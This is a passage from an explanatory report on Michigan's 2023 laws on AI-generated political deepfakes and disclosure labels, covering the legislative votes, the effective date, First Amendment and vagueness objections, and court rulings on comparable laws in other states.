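But the third Republican co-sponsor, Joseph Aragona, withdrew his support. He had co-sponsored all five bills in October. On November 1 he voted against every one, and after each vote he asked the House to remove his name as a co-sponsor. The House agreed each time. The journal does not include his reason for changing his mind. The MichiganVotes histories still list him as a co-sponsor, which makes Republican support look slightly broader than it was when the bills passed.

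The AI bills drew some Republican support on November 1, but at most seven of the 54 House Republicans voted for any of them. House Bill 4129, which protected election workers from intimidation, passed the House the same day by 56 to 54 with no Republican votes. House Republicans supported Senate Bill 385, another change to election law, in much larger numbers, and it passed that day by 93 to 17.

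In the Senate, unlike in the House, the AI bills got less Republican support than the bill to protect election workers. One Republican senator, Mark Huizenga, voted for the election worker bill, and none voted for the AI bills. "Bipartisan" is therefore accurate for the AI bills' sponsorship and just about defensible for the House votes, but wrong for the Senate votes.

### Signature and effective date

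Governor Whitmer signed the four bills on November 30, 2023, although MichiganVotes dates the signing to December 1. In the order of their bill numbers, they became Public Acts 263 (labels), 264 (the definition of AI), 265 (deepfakes) and 266 (the sentencing guidelines) of 2023.

The laws did not take effect immediately because that required a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The House approved immediate effect by voice vote, without a count. According to its journal, two-thirds of the members agreed, which for House Bill 5144 would have required support from at least 14 of the 50 members who had just voted against the bill. The Senate's journal records no attempt to give the AI bills immediate effect, for which the 20 Democrats would have needed six Republican votes.

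The start date therefore depended on when the Legislature ended its session. On November 9, the Senate voted 20 to 16, along party lines, to adjourn for the year on November 14. Republicans called this a paid vacation, and Senator Kevin Daley said no session had ended so early since 1967. He also said the real purpose was to let Michigan hold its presidential primary in February, since the start date of the law moving the primary also depended on when the session ended. Winnie Brinks, the Democratic majority leader, replied that Republicans had forced the early finish by refusing to give important laws immediate effect.

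The 90-day wait after November 14 ran through February 12, 2024, and the AI laws took effect on February 13, two weeks before the February 27 presidential primary. If the session had lasted until the end of December, the laws would have taken effect around the end of March, too late for that primary.

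## How strong were the objections about free speech, vagueness and enforcement?

The most serious objection to the package, that House Bill 5144 made some political speech a crime, got little attention in 2023. The labeling law was easier to defend, though its final wording has an odd flaw. Legislators chose to protect speakers from hasty court orders, so a deepfake released late in a campaign will usually stay up past election day.

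### Objections on the record in 2023

In its November 4, 2023, analysis, the House Fiscal Agency recorded concerns from House testimony about penalties, remedies and how to target bad actors without affecting anyone else, but no arguments against the bills.

The agency's list of positions recorded before the House committee does not include the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan, the Mackinac Center (a free-market think tank), the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, a national free-speech group) or any broadcaster. They may have commented elsewhere. Broadcasters had little reason to object, since House Bill 5141 exempted stations paid to run political ads.

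Among Republican legislators, Smit had called the bills unconstitutional, while DeBoyer worried about misused injunctions and Johnson about haste.

In a later deepfake case, FIRE and TechFreedom's *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026), filed on March 18, urged a federal appeals court to uphold a judgment against California. The brief is not evidence of what FIRE thought about Michigan's bills in 2023.

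### Free speech and the deepfake ban

The ban was vulnerable under two court decisions already available to legislators in 2023. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals. It rejected the idea that a statement loses First Amendment protection simply because it is false.

In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2016), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, considered Ohio's ban on knowingly or recklessly false statements about candidates. An anti-abortion group wanted to put up a billboard accusing Congressman Steve Driehaus of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion, and Driehaus complained to the state's elections commission.

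The court agreed that Ohio had a compelling interest in fair elections, but it struck the law down as too broad. A complaint could disrupt a campaign with no guarantee of a decision before the vote, and the commission had no way to screen out frivolous complaints before a hearing. The law also covered trivial falsehoods and applied to companies that merely carried someone else's message. The House Fiscal Agency's analysis mentions neither case.

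House Bill 5144 avoided several of Ohio's mistakes. It required actual knowledge, included a check against frivolous lawsuits and exempted fakes that were unlikely to affect votes. It also did not ban ordinary lies. A campaign could still falsely write that an opponent planned to close a hospital, but it could not fake a recording of the opponent announcing the plan.

The supporters' best argument is the distinction between a faked recording and a disputed claim in a leaflet. The recording is false evidence in the candidate's voice, which makes it more like impersonation or fraud. The ban also let people publish the fake if they added a disclaimer, which fits the supporters' claim that disclosure informs voters without restricting speech.

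The ban covers only fakes meant to harm a candidate, so a fake video of a candidate rescuing a child from a fire would be legal, even if it won thousands of votes. Courts also rarely accept rules that favor one side of an argument, which they call viewpoint discrimination. Legislators could have avoided both problems by covering flattering fakes too.

The other problem is that House Bill 5144, unlike House Bill 5141, does not exempt satire and parody. A satirist has to rely on the ban's other conditions, arguing that no reasonable viewer would believe the clip or that nobody meant to fool voters. Those conditions should protect most parody, but the satirist might have to make the argument as a criminal defendant. A satirist could avoid that risk by keeping a disclaimer on screen for the whole video.

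A court would probably apply strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Michigan could show the interest fairly easily, but it would have more trouble explaining why defamation suits, fact-checking and the candidate's own denial were not enough, or why it needed jail terms.

### The label rule

The label rule restricts much less. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Act No. 263* (2023), the final text of House Bill 5141, omitting the label from an ad carries a civil fine of up to $250, or $1,000 for a repeat violation. Flattering and hostile ads both need the label, so the rule avoids the viewpoint problem. The final version also dropped the injunctions the House had approved for labeling violations.

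The Supreme Court has generally let governments require political advertisers to disclose who paid for an ad. An AI label instead discloses how the ad was made, and labeling a harmless AI picture of a street doesn't help voters learn who wants their vote. The supporters' argument about disclosure is still stronger for the label requirement than for the deepfake ban.

The flaw is in the label's required wording. An ad needs a label if it contains any image, audio or video that AI generated "in whole or substantially", and the label must state that the advertisement itself was generated that way. If a two-minute video of a real speech showed one AI-generated picture for five seconds, the act, read literally, would make the campaign tell voters that AI generated all or most of the ad, which is false. A judge who accepted AI labels in general could still object to that requirement.

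The final rule also applies to people outside campaigns. The House version covered ads made by or for a candidate or committee, while the enacted definition covers any paid advertisement about a candidate, an election or a ballot question. A resident who pays $20 to promote an AI-illustrated post about a local tax must label it, though the same post needs no label if it is shared for free.

The rules for recorded phone calls are even stricter. Their AI disclaimer requirement is in an older section of the campaign finance law, which makes a knowing violation a misdemeanor punishable by up to 93 days in jail. The satire exemption does not cover that section, so one labeling violation remained a crime after the Senate's changes.

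### Words that leave room for argument

A law is unconstitutionally vague if people cannot tell what it forbids, and courts are stricter about this when the law restricts speech. Four terms in the package could raise this problem.

The main vague term in the label rule is "substantially," which the act does not define. If a campaign uses AI to remove traffic noise from a candidate's real voice, AI has altered the audio but probably not substantially generated it. If AI also rebuilds words that the noise drowned out, the answer is less clear. The risk of misjudging this is tolerable when the penalty is a small fine, and a cautious campaign can avoid it by adding the label.

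House Bill 5143 defines artificial intelligence so broadly that the term could include a phone camera's autofocus. The word "substantially" limits the effect of this definition in the label rule, but the deepfake ban has no such qualifier and applies to media "produced by" AI. If someone used an AI tool to cut a face out of a photograph and then assembled the fake by hand, it would be unclear whether AI "produced" the picture. The ban's other conditions do prevent anyone from being jailed just for using autofocus.

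The term "reasonable viewer" seems less worryingly vague than a critic of the bill might think, because juries regularly apply reasonable-person tests.

The phrase "reasonably likely" is harder to defend. The ban uses it twice, for harm to a candidate and for changed votes, without stating how much harm or how many votes. Requiring intent helps, since people usually know what they are trying to do, but they still can't tell how likely success must be for their conduct to be a crime.

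### One repost, a week before the vote

Suppose Dana, a Michigan resident, reposts a video seven days before a mayoral election. In it, a candidate appears to say that she will close half the city's fire stations. She never said this. Someone cloned her voice with AI, and the video has no disclaimer. Dana's liability depends on the Michigan Legislature's *Act No. 265* (2023), which added section 932f to the state's election law.

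The ban applies only to materially deceptive media. The clip qualifies because it shows speech that never happened, a reasonable viewer would believe it, and AI produced it. If someone had hired a voice actor instead of using AI, the ban would not apply, however convincing the result.

The act applies only if Dana also "distributes" the clip. It does not define the word, but reposting a video to followers almost certainly qualifies, even though someone else made it.

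Many cases would fail on the next condition, knowledge. If Dana believed the clip, or had doubts and did not check, she did not violate the act. In its analysis of the House-passed bill, the House Fiscal Agency wrote incorrectly that a plaintiff could win a lawsuit by proving reckless disregard. That wording came from the bill as introduced. The Michigan Legislature's *Substitute for House Bill No. 5144* (2023), the text the House passed, requires knowledge, as does the final act. Senate staff described the standard correctly in the Michigan Legislature's *Materially Deceptive Media* (2023).

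Suppose Dana did know. Seven days is well within the 90-day window, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that she meant to hurt the candidate's reputation or chances, and that "the distribution" was reasonably likely to do so. That phrase seems to refer to Dana's own repost, not the clip's whole run online. Likely harm would be hard to prove if she had 40 followers, most of them in Ohio, and much easier if she ran a neighborhood page with 20,000 members.

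The prosecutor would also have to prove that Dana meant to change votes by making people believe the clip, and that her repost was reasonably likely to succeed. The prosecutor could not prove this if Dana had written "look at this ridiculous fake" above the clip. A caption such as "Share before Tuesday!" would be useful evidence for the prosecution.

Under the act, a disclaimer would protect her only if it appeared in the video itself, from start to finish. A caption above the post would not be enough, although it would help show that she was not trying to fool anyone. If the clip was an edited version of a real speech, it would also have to cite the original, which someone who only reposts the clip may be unable to find.

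### Lawsuits and the election calendar

The candidate, the attorney general or a voter organization could also sue Dana for a permanent injunction, but would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that she knew the clip was false. The section does not provide for damages, but a successful plaintiff other than the attorney general may recover costs and attorney fees.

A judge must first check whether the complaint is frivolous. If the judge finds that it is, Dana does not have to respond while the plaintiff explains why the case should continue. If the explanation does not persuade the judge, the judge must dismiss the case and may make the plaintiff pay Dana's costs. The mandatory check answers part of DeBoyer's objection, but the judge can still leave Dana to pay those costs.

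The main weakness is timing. The act bars plaintiffs from seeking a preliminary injunction, and Michigan's court rules ordinarily give a defendant at least 21 days to answer a complaint. If a candidate sued the morning after Dana's repost, the election would probably be decided before Dana had to answer. Even if the candidate won the suit, the ruling would bind only Dana, and other people's copies would stay online. A criminal case is unlikely to be faster.

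However, the bar usefully reduces the risk DeBoyer raised, that a candidate would use a court order to suppress a genuine recording. This makes the law easier to defend in court, but it also means the law's practical value depends mostly on deterrence, which should work better on campaign staff than on anonymous accounts.

### Later rulings on other states' laws

Courts have since considered similar laws in California, Minnesota and Montana. None of these rulings binds Michigan's courts, but several of the arguments also apply to the Michigan bills.

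California's AB 2839 is the best-known example. Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California* describes it as a ban on knowingly and with malice distributing certain deceptive election content in the 120 days before an election and, in some cases, for 60 days afterward. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad with an AI version of her voice, sued the day the governor signed the bill in September 2024.

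Judge John Mendez blocked the California law that October and ruled against it again in *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). He accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them. But he found that the law discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished fakes that hurt candidates but not those that helped them. House Bill 5144 also punishes only fakes that hurt candidates.

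Mendez also found "reasonably likely to harm" too vague. A fake clip of a candidate calling for open borders might please her supporters and put off everyone else, so whether it harms her depends on who sees it. California's lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris parody. Mendez wrote that disclaimers on satire "would kill the joke".

Michigan's law is narrower than California's in important ways. California let anyone who received a deceptive clip sue for damages, even if the defendant had only republished it, and Mendez considered this the law's biggest departure from traditional limits on speech. Michigan allows fewer plaintiffs and no damages. It also requires intent to deceive voters, which would probably protect Kohls, who labeled his video as parody. But Michigan's law allows jail sentences, and it lets voter organizations sue, while Mendez suggested limiting lawsuits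 to injured candidates.

Requiring knowledge might not have satisfied him either. Middle Tennessee State University, which publishes a First Amendment encyclopedia, quotes his view that the Constitution protects even knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm. He relied on *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the Supreme Court's leading libel case. His view seems too sweeping for lies about a person, since *Sullivan* lets officials win damages for defamatory statements the speaker knew were false.

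The injunction protects only the three named plaintiffs, and California has appealed. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by Kohls's lawyers, listed briefs through March 2026 but no appeals court decision as of August 2026. Mendez also struck down a companion law on large platforms, citing a federal statute that shields websites from liability for users' posts. That ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), matters less for Michigan because the state's law does not order platforms to remove anything.

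Courts have not struck down Minnesota's law so far, for reasons mostly unrelated to whether it violates free speech. Like Michigan's, it makes it a crime to share some deepfakes within 90 days of an election. But intent to influence the election is enough under Minnesota's law, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*, so the law can cover flattering fakes as well as harmful ones.

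Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, challenged Minnesota's political deepfake law in 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court refused in February 2026 to block the law during the case because Franson had waited 16 months to ask. Elon Musk's company X brought a separate case, arguing partly that the law was too vague for platforms to follow. In December 2025, a judge rejected X's claim under the federal website statute because X had not shown it could be harmed. The judge did not decide X's First Amendment claim.

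Montana's law may be the closest comparison because it also lets people publish a deepfake if they disclose it. It applies in the 60 days before an election. A political committee mailed voters real photographs of Republican candidates, altered to add pride flags and pronoun buttons. Drew reported in *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law* that one of the candidates, Jennifer Carlson, said the law did not stop people from lying about her: "It requires them to disclose that they did and they didn't." The committee replied that the state was forcing it to label its own protected speech as false.

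On September 16, 2026, Judge Susan Watters sided with the committee. She found that the law discriminated by content and viewpoint and was probably too broad to survive strict scrutiny, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. Her preliminary injunction protects only the committee and its treasurer, Dan Bartel. Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* that the injunction cleared the way for their planned general election ads.

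Michigan's ban might cover less of that mailer. Waving a flag is conduct, but wearing a button is arguably just appearance. Montana's law includes appearance, while Michigan removed it from its definition. Michigan would also have to prove that AI produced the pictures and that the committee meant to deceive voters. Even so, the ruling weakens the argument that a disclaimer option makes a deepfake ban constitutional.

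### Michigan's law since 2024

No court appears to have ruled on Michigan's law, and no lawsuit against it has drawn wide attention. It is unclear whether any prosecutor or candidate has used it. Legislators had not amended the deepfake ban as of July 2025, when the official text of section 932f, the Michigan Legislature's *Distribution of materially deceptive media* (2023), listed only the original act in its history.
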